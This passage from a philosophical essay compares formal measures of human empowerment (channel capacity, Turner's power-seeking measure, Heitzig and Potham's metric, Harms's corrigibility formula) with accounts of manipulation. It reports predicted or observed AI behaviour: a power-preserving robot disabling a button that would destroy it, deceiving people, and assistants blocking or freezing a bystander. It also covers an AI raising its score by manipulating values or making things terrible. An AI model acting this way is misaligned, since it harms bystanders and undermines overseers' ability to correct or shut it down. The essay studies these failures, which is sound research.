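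The conflict is easy to see if we strengthen the condition slightly, so that any option worse than the best one available adds no valuable freedom. If every rational person would prefer a palace to either of two cottages, someone offered the palace gains no valuable freedom when the cottages are offered too. Yet if rational people could disagree about which cottage is better, a choice between the cottages alone has some value, and adding the palace shouldn't remove it.

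A defender of counting can reply that all this concerns the value of freedom, which Ryan distinguishes from its extent. A person who can walk into a fire does seem to have an ability that a person locked out of the room lacks, even though neither would use it. But replacing Nora's door to the street with a door to a fire leaves the count unchanged, so the count is a poor guide to how much power she has lost.

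### How much information an action could carry

In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005), Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv looked for one quantity that could guide any creature, whatever its goals. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a forum post about AI, quotes their remark that "to a person more money means more opportunities and more options", just as higher social status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates. They called the quantity empowerment, although it measures how much power someone has, not an increase in it. Engineers call it a channel capacity, a less confusing name here.

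The idea is to ask how much you could learn about where Nora ends up by learning what she did. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of each possibility, the uncertainty is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

The information that an action *A* carries about the resulting state *S* is the amount by which learning the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The channel capacity $\mathfrak{E}$ is the most information the action could carry, over all the probabilities *p*(*a*) with which the person might choose her actions:

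$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S\mid A), \qquad \mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

If Nora chose each door a quarter of the time, you would start with 2 bits of uncertainty about which room she was in, and learning which door she took would remove all of it. No other way of choosing gives more than 2 bits, so that is her channel capacity. With two doors it is 1 bit, and with one door it is 0. The full definition covers a sequence of actions and the final state. If each room had four more doors to new rooms, two moves would give Nora 4 bits.

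The measure also applies to unreliable options. Suppose Nora has two doors, and a fault sends her to the wrong room 10 percent of the time. If she chooses evenly, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which room she ends up in, and about 0.47 bits remain after you learn which door she chose, so the capacity is about 0.53 bits. If instead the door jams 10 percent of the time and leaves her in the lobby, the capacity is 0.9 bits. She reaches the room she wanted nine times out of ten in both cases. The capacities differ because an observer can see that a jammed door has failed, which matters for sending messages but matters for Nora's power mainly if she can try again.

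In a world without chance, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of different states a person can reach. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that it is zero if every action leads to the same state. Two doors to the garden therefore count once, and replacing the kitchen door with a second garden door reduces Nora's capacity from 2 bits to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. This result assumes that the description of the world records only which room she is in. If it records her position to the inch, the two garden doors lead to different states. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of description explicit by adding a "sensor" to the formula, which selects the parts of the future state that the agent wants to control. Deciding which differences matter is the same problem that similarity raised for counting.

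### Why the maximum includes unused power

Nora always goes to the garden, so learning which door she took tells you nothing you didn't know. The information in her habit is 0 bits, but her channel capacity is still 2 bits. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that channel capacity is the maximum over every possible way of choosing actions, while the probabilities with which actions lead to states stay fixed. Her habits therefore don't affect it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes the behavior that achieves the maximum as a way to score a situation, not as a model of what the person will do.

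The woman's savings can therefore count towards her empowerment under the formula even though she never touched them, because she could have bought a house with them. Locking every door except the one to the garden would reduce Nora's empowerment from 2 bits to 0, even though she would still go to the garden every day.

Omitting the maximum from the formula leads to what Morriss called the exercise fallacy. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) omit it in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, where they define "effective empowerment" as the information in the actions that people's actual policies produce. Taken literally, this definition gives Nora the same score as a prisoner with one door. In their experiments, however, they estimate effective empowerment by having simulated people act at random. This counts most of the power that people don't use, because someone who chose among Nora's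 doors at random would score 2 bits.

The maximum can also count options that a person doesn't know how to use. If the prisoner who doesn't know the combination to his cell can enter only one sequence of seven digits, his channel capacity is 1 bit, the same as if he had the key, because one sequence opens the door and the others leave it shut. If he pressed digits at random, his action would carry about 0.0000025 bits. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* gives another example: some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so under a naive calculation, you already control that money. The post suggests considering only actions that a person with limited computing power could work out. That would exclude options people don't use because they don't know how, but keep those they don't want.

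Another problem is that the formula treats every difference in outcomes as equally important. Suppose, to adapt an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, that Nora now has three moves in the lobby and may wait on any of them. An assistant can either unlock the four doors or turn on a panel of seven light switches, but not both. With the doors unlocked, she can leave by any door on any move, or never leave, which gives 13 possible histories, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. With the panel on, she can flip one switch or none on each move, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. An assistant that maximized her channel capacity would therefore turn on the panel and leave the doors locked.

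The number wouldn't change, either, if someone deceived or otherwise manipulated Nora by swapping the signs on the four doors.

### The best result, averaged over possible goals

One can avoid the preference for light switches by considering what people might want to do with their options. Alexander Turner and colleagues do this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), where they define power as the best result an agent could achieve for a goal, averaged over many possible goals. A goal here is a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to each outcome. For a single choice, the formula reduces to

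$$\text{Power} = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[\max_a R(a)\right],$$

where *D* is the distribution from which the goals come and *R*(*a*) is the reward for the outcome of action *a*. (The general version adds up rewards over a long future, gives later ones less weight, leaves out the reward for the present state and rescales the result.)

Suppose each room's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. With *n* doors, the chance that none of the rewards exceeds *x* is $x^n$, so the average best reward is

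$$\int_0^1 (1-x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The result is 0.8 with four doors, about 0.67 with two and 0.5 with one. The formula averages over goals Nora might have had, so her love of the garden doesn't affect the result, and power she doesn't use counts here too.

| Nora's doors | Number of options | Channel capacity in bits | Average best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, to different rooms | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
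| Two, to different rooms | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Four, two of them to the garden | 4 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| Four, one of them to a burning room | 4 | 2 | 0.8, or 0.75 if every goal gives the fire a reward of 0 |

The first three rows are in the same order under all three measures, but the distances between them differ. Going from one door to two adds 1 bit, and so does going from two to four. By Turner's measure, the second door adds more than the third and fourth combined.

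The last row shows where choosing the goals requires judgment. If the rewards are independent and uniform, the burning room is as likely as the garden to be the best place to go. The score is 0.75 only if someone decides that goals favoring the burning room aren't worth including. The choice of goals can change scores greatly. If each shade of gray has an independent reward, the prison's four hundred shades score 400/401, or about 0.998, while a choice among three careers scores 0.75. If every goal treats the shades alike, they score 0.5, the same as having no choice.

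This judgment can be made without considering welfare. A designer who leaves out goals that favor burning rooms may only be predicting what people could want. But leaving out goals that favor smoking because smoking is bad for people makes welfare part of the measure. If *D* contains only Nora's actual goal, her power is the satisfaction she gets from the garden, so locking the other doors doesn't reduce it.

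### Counting goals a person could reach

Turner's formula assumes that people choose perfectly, so it credits the prisoner with finding the combination whenever he wants to get out. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use a model of how people actually behave. For each goal *g* in a set of possible goals, they estimate the probability *V*(*g*) that a person would achieve it if she pursued it, given what she knows and how often she makes mistakes. Her power in bits is

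$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V(g)^{\zeta}.$$

The exponent ζ, usually set to 2, is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. If being in each room is a separate goal, Nora's four doors again give log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Two doors that send her to the wrong room 10 percent of the time give log₂(0.81 + 0.81), or about 0.7 bits. The prisoner with one attempt at the lock has almost 0 bits, while a prisoner with the key has 1. Power can be negative. If a lottery sends Nora to one of the four rooms whatever she does, she has log₂(4 × 1/16) = −2 bits.

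In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive this form from axioms. Two of the axioms are that a person's power doesn't change when goals are relabeled or when a goal nobody can reach is added. Since each goal counts equally, a person's measured power depends heavily on how the goals are listed. If a designer replaces "be in the garden" with "be by the pond" and "be by the roses", Nora can reach five goals instead of four and her power rises to about 2.32 bits, though the building hasn't changed.

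Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, without needing data about any particular person. The list would then reflect what people commonly want, but it might leave out a wish that matters enormously to one person and to hardly anyone else. They also suggest that an AI could give more weight to goals it infers a person has. That would probably make the AI more useful, but it would also make the measure more desire-based.

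The choice of formula also matters in randomly generated situations. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 sets of 50 situations, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes, and treated every outcome as a possible goal. They ranked the situations in each set by channel capacity and by a score that rises with Heitzig and Potham's measure. The average rank correlation was 0.58, so the two rankings put about four out of five pairs of situations in the same order.

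### What happened when the measures guided assistants

Heitzig and Potham tested their measure on a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from a square she wanted to reach. The robot assisting her didn't know her goal and treated every open cell as a possible goal. It learned only from how much its actions increased her power over time. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. This shows that an assistant can be helpful without working out what someone wants, but it is weak evidence about harder settings, since the robot had only one person to help and she faced one obvious obstacle.

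They also worked out what such a robot would do in other simple situations. When offering a person options, it would stop at about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where β describes how reliably the person picks what she wants. That is about six options when β and ζ are both 2. A robot that maximized channel capacity would instead offer as many options as possible.

In a 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham consider a person who gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time. If the robot obeys at once, her probability of achieving her goal, discounted for delay, is 0.89. If it first asks her to confirm, the figure rises to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it slightly because it adds delay and more chances for a mistake, so they expect the robot to ask once. An assistant that maximized channel capacity would have no reason to ask, since the formula ignores mistakes in choosing.

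Some of the other predictions are less welcome. The robot would usually let people pause it, but it would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would reduce what they could achieve.

An assistant that only tries to keep someone's options open may stop her from using them, because people often have to give up some options to use others. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes an earlier experiment in which Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues trained an assistant to keep as many states as possible within another agent's reach. When the assistant planned far enough ahead, it opened a door for the other agent and got out of the way. When it planned only a short way ahead, it blocked the entrance to a tunnel that led to a large reward, because an agent in a tunnel can go to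 fewer places.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence over what comes next when she is writing predictable code, so the assistant should write those parts and stop when there is a real decision to make. For each piece of code in their training data, they used a language model to find the longest continuation that was still sufficiently predictable, and trained the assistant to suggest it.

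In tests with a second language model playing the programmer, this increased the share of difficult problems solved by an average of 192 percent compared with an assistant trained on the same data in a more standard way. They then ran a blinded study with 18 people, each of whom used this assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens, or word fragments:

| | Assistant trained to empower | Untrained assistant |
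|---|---|---|
| Would most enjoy using | 78% | 22% |
| Average number of suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

These results support stopping early, but they are weaker evidence about channel capacity. The training method never calculates channel capacity. It uses predictability as a rough upper limit on effective empowerment, and the same method could be recommended just because long, uncertain suggestions are annoying. People preferred the assistant, which is evidence that it served them well but not necessarily that it gave them more power.

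### When empowering one person disempowers another

Yang and colleagues added a bystander. In their simulations, a user and a bystander move toward their own goals on a five-by-five grid, with walls and boxes in the way, and an assistant learns to help the user. One version of the assistant learns to increase the user's effective empowerment over the next three moves, while the other infers the user's goal and helps her reach it. The bystander counts as disempowered if his effective empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. Each row below covers 100 random layouts.

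| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when the assistant empowers the user | Bystander disempowered when the assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In others, it arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. When it was pursuing the user's inferred goal and could freeze the bystander for three moves, it did so almost every time he came near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it had less reason to do this when increasing the user's empowerment, because it already calculated her empowerment as if the bystander moved at random.

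The percentages depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no use for that corner. The bystander counts as disempowered because a random assistant would sometimes have freed him, even though he lost nothing he had at the start. The example of Batman and the golf clubs raises the same problem for welfare. An empowerment measure that doesn't mention harm can still require a choice of what to compare a person's situation with.

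Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment in 106 other layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached her goals less often. The sum gives both people equal weight, which is one choice among many, and a formula for each person's power doesn't determine how to weigh one person's power against another's.

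Heitzig and Potham propose a rule for this that protects those with the least power. It has an adjustable parameter ξ for how much inequality matters:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person *h* in bits. Suppose everyone has 1 bit, which amounts to one reliable choice between two goals. If ξ is 1, taking away one person's only choice is worse than any gain to one other person could make up for. If ξ is 2, even unlimited gains to three others aren't enough. Someone has to choose ξ, and that is a judgment about fairness, which people could make without agreeing on what is good for anyone.

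## Whether empowerment can be defined before manipulation is

In *The Morality of Freedom*, the philosopher Joseph Raz argues that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't interfere with a person's options. Instead, it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions ..." (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If Raz is right, and power depends only on what a person could do, someone could manipulate you all your life without reducing your power.

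Suppose Nora goes to the garden because the caretaker, who earns a commission from the garden café, has spent months hinting to her that interesting people sit in the garden and dull people sit in the library. By now she wants to go only to the garden. He never lied to her about where the doors lead, and she could still walk into the library. So she still has four options and a channel capacity of 2 bits, as she did before she met him, and a measure that averages over the goals she might have had doesn't change either. Nora's score on Heitzig and Potham's measure also stays the same, because it is based on possible goals. They chose this deliberately, since people's actual goals change and an AI can't reliably identify them. Yet many people would say that the caretaker decides where she goes.

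Raz's remark doesn't fit every kind of manipulation. In a case from Joel Rudinow, retold in the encyclopedia, a malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fools a police officer into thinking he is about to kill himself. The psychiatrist on duty sees through him, but hospital rules force her to admit him once the officer requests it. The malingerer manipulates her by taking away her option of sending him home. Emotional blackmail also removes an option, since Tonya can no longer refuse Irving and keep him as a friend. Some lies also reduce what people can do. If the caretaker swapped the signs on the doors, Nora would set out for the library and end up in the kitchen, and her score on Heitzig and Potham's measure would fall.

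A capacity-based analysis can count these as losses of power without mentioning manipulation. It has difficulty with influences like the caretaker's hints, which change only what Nora chooses.

### Keeping the two apart

Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, would accept that Nora is both manipulated and as powerful as ever. In the comments on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he writes that "empowerment is not the absence of being manipulated", although he thinks more powerful people tend to do more of the manipulating.

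A distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* supports him. It defines freedom as the ability to act, which on some accounts includes having the resources and power to get what one wants, and autonomy as the independence and authenticity of the desires that move a person. By these definitions, the caretaker has interfered with Nora's autonomy but not her freedom. Some philosophers, however, use "positive freedom" to mean roughly what others mean by "autonomy". Raz discusses autonomy in two chapters of *The Morality of Freedom*, and *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that his account is deeply relational. That would help explain why he cares about how the caretaker treats Nora as well as which doors she can open.

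The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class. The class opens new careers to her and makes her better at reflecting critically on herself. Suppose a classmate takes it because the teacher gave him honest advice, and both students qualify for the same jobs. If empowerment excluded manipulation, the class would have empowered only the classmate. That is hard to believe, because both students can now do the same things.

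The entry uses the case to ask whether manipulation always undermines autonomy. Someone who thinks it does can say that the teacher reduced the student's autonomy briefly but increased it overall. No one needs to make this argument about power, because the student's power was not reduced even on the day she enrolled, when she could have chosen another class.

But the teacher manipulates the student only into gaining power, and then lets her decide for herself which career to pursue. The caretaker controls how Nora uses the power she has, so Nora is more like Barnhill's fictional Bush. Cheney flattered Bush because Bush was president and could order an invasion. The flattery would have been useless to Cheney if it had taken that power away. The malingerer likewise chose a police officer because the officer had the power to get him admitted. People often manipulate others because those others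 are powerful, which is difficult to explain if a manipulated person has no power.

Cheney gained power over what Bush did, but only as long as Bush remained president and kept responding to flattery. It therefore seems more accurate to say that Cheney had power over a powerful man than that Bush had lost his power to Cheney, as one could object.

Keeping the concepts apart makes empowering people a less attractive goal. Cannell admits that an AI aiming at human empowerment might find manipulating people the best way to increase their long-term potential. He compares this with the tradeoffs parents face in raising children, and thinks any approach to AI alignment will have to make similar ones. In his original post, he presents indifference to people's particular values as an advantage. He thinks the values that differ most from the pursuit of power are the most likely to change, so building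 them into an AI permanently could be disastrous. That worry is reasonable, but if changes in Nora's values don't affect how empowered she is, then who changed them and why doesn't affect it either.

A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that the problem arises only when people hand over part of their decision-making. A technology that lets people control far more matter and energy, but has no intelligence of its own, would simply empower them. For a bicycle or a bank account, then, empowerment and manipulation can be kept separate without difficulty.

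### Requiring that people act freely

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, included the absence of manipulation in his 2024 attempt to define "corrigible" AI, meaning AI that helps people find and correct its flaws. He defines people's power over something as the extent to which their values, through their actions, cause it to go the way they want. They can have power over things they don't care about if they would have affected those things had their values been different. Harms also wants people to be able to correct the AI freely, which requires that they not be in handcuffs and that nothing outside them be manipulating their values or controlling how they process information so as to hide some outcomes from them.

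None of this mentions welfare. Harms says that you can manipulate people into something better than they would have chosen, and empower people who then choose badly or never use their power.

He illustrates the part about causes with a queen called Alice, who rates meals from −100 to 100. She gives pizza 80, cake 10 and broccoli −50, and she orders her favorite 90 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent of the time. Her power is how much better she does when her order comes from her own tastes *v* than when it comes from tastes *v′* drawn at random:

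$$\text{Power} = \mathbb{E}[v(\text{meal})\mid \text{order from } v] - \mathbb{E}[v(\text{meal})\mid \text{order from } v'].$$

If her servants bring what she ordered 70 percent of the time and each other meal 15 percent of the time, her own orders get her an average of 44.5 and random orders get her 13.3, so her power is about 31. If they always bring what she ordered, her power rises to about 57. If they ignore her orders and read her tastes from her face, she gets pizza every day and her power is zero, because her orders make no difference.

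Some manipulation reduces power on this definition even without the word "freely". Suppose the caretaker's guilt trips made Nora go to the garden every day, even when she wanted to read. Her wants would no longer affect where she went, so she would have no power in Harms's sense. Her score on Heitzig and Potham's measure would also fall from 2 bits to 0, because she would fail at every goal except reaching the garden. In the original case, the caretaker changed her wants, but they still determine where she goes.

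Harms saw this problem. His full formula averages over many possible sets of values, so an AI that maximized it would have no aversion to brainwashing people and would do it if that increased their power. (He has since discarded the formula because an AI could raise the score by making things terrible in the situations that the formula subtracts, including the ordinary one in which people's orders match their values.) To exclude the caretaker, Harms therefore has to rely on the requirement that people act freely.

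This makes the account circular. To empower Nora is to increase what she can freely do, and she acts freely only if nobody is manipulating her. But Harms also suggests that "manipulation", as he uses it, is synonymous with "disempowerment". If so, we have to know whether the caretaker disempowers Nora to tell whether he manipulates her, and vice versa. Requiring that her values cause what happens doesn't help, because the caretaker supplied her present values. We would have to specify the values she would have had without manipulation.

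One way to avoid the circularity is to take a definition of manipulation from elsewhere. On Noggle's 1996 account, for example, empowering Nora would mean increasing what she can do without anyone trying to lead her away from ideals for belief, desire and emotion. But every dispute about manipulation would then also be a dispute about empowerment. We couldn't say whether a new bank account empowered Nora until we had decided whether the ideals that matter are hers, her influencer's or objective ones.

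*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models, also illustrates a practical problem. It counts people as disempowered in a situation if their view of reality is distorted, or if their value judgments or actions are out of line with their own values. On this definition, the caretaker has disempowered Nora if her love of the garden isn't authentically hers. But researchers can't easily observe which values are authentic, so the study mostly measures the *potential* for disempowerment, for instance by looking for users who delegate moral judgments to the AI. Sometimes there is more direct evidence, such as a user writing "I can't believe I listened to what you said". Nora would never write that, because she is happy in the garden. The measure may also include people whom nobody has manipulated, and who delegate moral judgments only because they are busy or unsure of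 themselves.

The study does identify one way manipulation can reduce power later. People who act on distorted beliefs or inauthentic values may end up in situations that reflect those distortions. If Nora likes the garden so much that she lets her library card lapse and loses touch with her friends at the library, she will have fewer options than before. A capacity-based analysis can count that loss when it happens, without assuming that manipulation always leads to it.

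### Comparing with what the person would have wanted anyway

Harms's provisional way out of the circle is to compare people's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a formal version of the same comparison. Let ξ be the course that a person's values take over time, π what the system does, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ a policy of doing nothing. The system influences her values if

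$$P(\xi\mid\pi)\neq P(\xi\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

An objective creates an incentive for influence if all the best ways of achieving it change how a person's values develop. The caretaker has such an incentive if he can't earn the largest possible commission without changing what Nora wants. The paper offers this as a definition of influence, whether good or bad. Harms, who doesn't know how to distinguish good influence on values from bad, suggests discouraging both until someone finds a better definition.

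He does so by multiplying the AI's score for empowering someone by the similarity between the values she is likely to have and those she would have had otherwise. The similarity is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose that Nora, left alone, is equally likely to prefer the garden or the library, and that after months of hints the chance that she prefers the garden is 90 percent. Harms suggests $e^{-D}$ as one measure of similarity, where *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here *D* is about 0.37, so the similarity is about 0.69, and an AI that gave her these hints would lose 31 percent of its score. Its final score would still be higher if changing her wants let it raise its empowerment score by half.

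This comparison doesn't mention manipulation, so it breaks the circle. But suppose that, instead of anyone dropping hints, an AI truthfully tells Nora that the library's heating has failed. She is now 90 percent likely to prefer the garden, and on a simple reading of the formula the AI again loses 31 percent of its score. Harms had already acknowledged that his proposal would discourage an AI from discussing even the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that Harms had understated the problem, because plain facts can change what people want.

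Harms replied that he meant only terminal values, the things people want for their own sake, and not their plans for getting them. The AI may tell him that the store is closed, so that he no longer wants to go there, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. He also described taking a detour on his drive home from work after finding that an accident had closed the road. The news changed his plan without changing how he judged the possible outcomes. Similarly, Nora wanted to be warm all along, so telling her about the heating doesn't lower the AI's score. Byrnes then added a note to his post saying that he might have overstated his objection.

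The reply works for stores and heating, but the pig example is harder. The stories might be true, and a woman who hears them might say that she had always cared about suffering but hadn't known how much pigs endure. In that case, she has only learned how to act on an old value. Or she might say that she now cares about pigs for their own sake. Many people couldn't tell which description was right, and it would be odd if the same accurate stories were harmless on one and objectionable on the other. Harms agrees that his proposal is a bad one, and says he does worry about an AI that warps his values by telling him a series of facts.

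Harms also concedes that other influencers are a problem for his proposal. Suppose the caretaker is about to start hinting, and an AI could stop him. Stopping him would make Nora's wants differ from what they would have been had the AI done nothing, so protecting her counts against the AI. Harms says that in the extreme case, the AI might manipulate people on behalf of whoever would have manipulated them in its absence. He calls the version he proposed "obviously inadequate".

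A shorter comparison would help with this. Harms imagines that the AI has a minuscule chance of freezing for one minute, and compares people's values with what they would be if it had just frozen. An AI could then build someone a fortress against manipulators if she asked for one, because a minute's inaction would hardly change her values. But short comparisons make slow influence look negligible. If an AI moved Nora from 50 percent to 90 percent in 400 equal steps, and we compared each step only with skipping that step, the product of the 400 similarities would be about 0.999, compared with 0.69 for moving her there all at once.

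Harms's comparison also misses the nurse's influence on her patient, because she changed his decision without changing his terminal values. He wanted to live and liked to please people both before and after she flirted with him. Comparing decisions instead of values would count her as an influence, but it would also count a doctor who persuaded him honestly.

### Manipulation as a loss of power over one's own choices

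If power can be defined first, one might define manipulation as influence that reduces people's power over their own choices. This would explain why we naturally say that Nora isn't in charge. Harms similarly suggests that manipulation is disempowerment, but he uses "manipulation" very broadly. His examples include handcuffing people, blocking their path, and shining a light in their eyes to ruin their night vision. A definition closer to ordinary usage would include only influences that work through the target's mind.

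The nurse's patient is a problem even for the narrower definition. He knew what the pill was and could have left it in the cup. Nothing in the story suggests that refusing was impossible for him, as touching the red candy was for Lehrer's man. If it had been, the nurse would have taken a power away from him. The encyclopedia quotes a similar case from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug, and he is intimidated and takes it. Faden, Beauchamp and King count this as manipulation, although the patient finds it awkward and difficult, but not overwhelmingly difficult, to resist. If Sarah Buss is right that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make a choice, such cases are normal.

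A defender could say that power comes in degrees, and that the nurse made refusing harder. But "harder" can't just mean "less likely". Suppose the flirting raised the chance that the patient would take the pill from 5 percent to 90 percent. By Dahl's measure, the nurse's power over him was 0.85. A doctor who got the same result by showing him survival figures would have had just as much power over him, yet he wouldn't have lost any control over his decision. "Harder" might instead mean that refusing had a drawback, such as disappointing someone he liked. This fits the intimidated patient well, but not the caretaker, who made the garden more attractive to Nora without making the library any harder to choose.

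Some manipulation does take away power over one's choices. If Irving makes Tonya doubt her judgment until she relies on his, she may be unable to make decisions alone even after he has gone. The encyclopedia suggests that this tactic may make people more vulnerable to further manipulation. It also cites Michael Cholbi's observation that manipulators can wear down a person's resistance to temptation until she forms intentions that don't reflect her considered values. But illness and lack of sleep can do the same, and the nurse's patient lost no comparable power.

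The definition is more plausible if we consider power over time. Suppose that in January, before the hints began, Nora loved the library. The caretaker would have had her in the garden by June whatever she had loved in January, so in January she had no power over where she would go in June. One of Byrnes's commenters proposes a similar test. An AI that manipulates people into wanting pink ponies will adapt its arguments to each person, so we can predict, without knowing anything about these people, that they will all want ponies. If the AI counsels them instead, what they end up wanting depends on what they are like.

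This test counts the caretaker as a manipulator and doesn't use the word "freely". But the commenter admits that intelligent people who receive enough good advice should sometimes reach the same answer. If a surveyor shows everyone in the building that the library's ceiling is about to collapse, they will all stay out of the library, whatever they loved in January, and he hasn't manipulated any of them. To exclude the surveyor, one would have to add that a manipulator doesn't get his result by showing people good reasons for it. That addition is a process-based analysis of manipulation, and it would count the nurse as a manipulator whether or not her patient lost any power.

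## The view that neither term has a neutral definition

Anyone who says the surveyor isn't a manipulator because he shows people good reasons needs a view about which reasons are good. That view looks like a value judgment, even though it isn't about anyone's welfare. If every workable definition of manipulation or power depends on such judgments, people who disagree about values will disagree about who manipulated whom and who has power, even if their definitions leave out welfare.

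Someone may doubt that a term has a neutral definition because they think any definition will contain values, or because they think no definition will capture the concept at all. Some writers who hold the second view think the concept itself is neutral.

### Wood's case against moralized definitions

The philosopher Allen Wood prefers to avoid moralized definitions of words such as "coercion", "manipulation" and "exploitation", because he thinks these words are most useful when they refer to facts. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that moral argument should go beyond expressing approval and disapproval and identify objective facts about a situation that give us good reasons for them.

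Suppose we define manipulation as wrongful influence other than coercion. A colleague tells a nurse that she shouldn't have flirted with her patient because that was manipulation. Under this definition, he has told her only that it was wrong because it was wrong. If she thinks the flirting was fine, she will deny that it was manipulation, and the word won't help them settle whether it was wrong. If "manipulation" instead refers to a particular way of influencing people, whether or not it is wrong, they can agree that she influenced her patient in that way and then argue about whether she should have.

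Justified manipulation is also a problem for moralized definitions. In the encyclopedia's example, an interrogator named Irving manipulates Tonya, a captured terrorist, into revealing where she has hidden a bomb in a city. Most people would probably say that he manipulated her and was right to. One could reply that manipulation always counts against an act, even when something more important counts in its favor. Sunstein mentions this reply when he considers, and rejects, the idea that "manipulative" is like "generous" or "cruel", words that both describe and evaluate an act.

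*Exploitation* (Wood, 1995) uses the same method. It defines exploiting people as making use of them by taking advantage of a vulnerability, which doesn't make exploitation wrong by definition. We usually condemn it because of a separate moral belief that it is shameful to exploit people and degrading to be exploited. Someone could reject this belief and still accept the definition.

Wood's account of coercion is harder to keep free of values. According to Gerald Harrison's 2015 review of the collection *Manipulation*, Wood thinks people act under coercion if they choose something because they have no acceptable alternative. A shopkeeper who hands his money to a gunman could have refused and died. We can call that alternative unacceptable without saying that the gunman did wrong. Wood's account doesn't even require a gunman, because natural forces can also leave a person without acceptable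 alternatives. But someone still has to decide how bad an alternative must be to count as unacceptable. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* uses "moralized" for any account on which coercion requires prior normative judgments, and by that broader standard Wood's account may be moralized. So a definition can avoid Wood's objection and still not be neutral.

### Values under other names

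Most definitions that leave out welfare raise the same suspicion, because they refer to ideals, mistakes, reasons or options that count, and someone has to decide what these are.

| Expression | Case | What one has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ideals for emotion | Janice's father makes her feel guilty about going to Brazil | How much she owes her worried parents |
| Mistakes | A father gives in to nagging and buys his daughter a phone | Whether he still thought he shouldn't |
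| Good reasons | The patient takes his medicine to please the nurse | Whether pleasing her is a good reason to take it |
| Options that count | A prisoner can choose among four hundred shades of gray | Whether the difference between two shades matters |

The judgment about Janice is clearly moral, but the one about the phone isn't, because an observer could find out what the father thought without having any opinion about children and phones. The judgment about the shades of gray may or may not be moral, depending on whether the designer is deciding what prisoners ought to care about or predicting what they could want.

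"Reasons" is the most ambiguous of these words. According to the encyclopedia, reasons can be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, and accounts like Gorin's and Renzo's are difficult to evaluate until we know which kind they refer to. If they refer to prudential reasons, which come from a person's own good, then they define the term by reference to welfare after all.

A defender can reply that norms of good reasoning are different from norms of welfare. Sunstein's mother told his father, who had an incurable brain tumor, that the doctors hadn't found anything serious. Sunstein doesn't know whether she was wrong to lie, and it is at least as hard to know whether the lie made his father better off. But it clearly caused his father to believe something false about his health. Here we can apply the norm that beliefs should be true without deciding what was good for him or what she should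 have done, just as we can call a chess move a blunder without thinking it matters who wins.

I find this reply convincing for beliefs, but only partly for emotions. Fear is appropriate when there is danger, and danger is the prospect of harm. To say that Irving made Tonya more afraid of her partner than she should be, we need some idea of how badly her partner might hurt her. So whether her fear is accurate depends partly on welfare, but this doesn't settle whether Irving's influence has to be bad for her. Guilt is appropriate only if one has done something wrong, so judging whether Janice should feel guilty requires a moral view.

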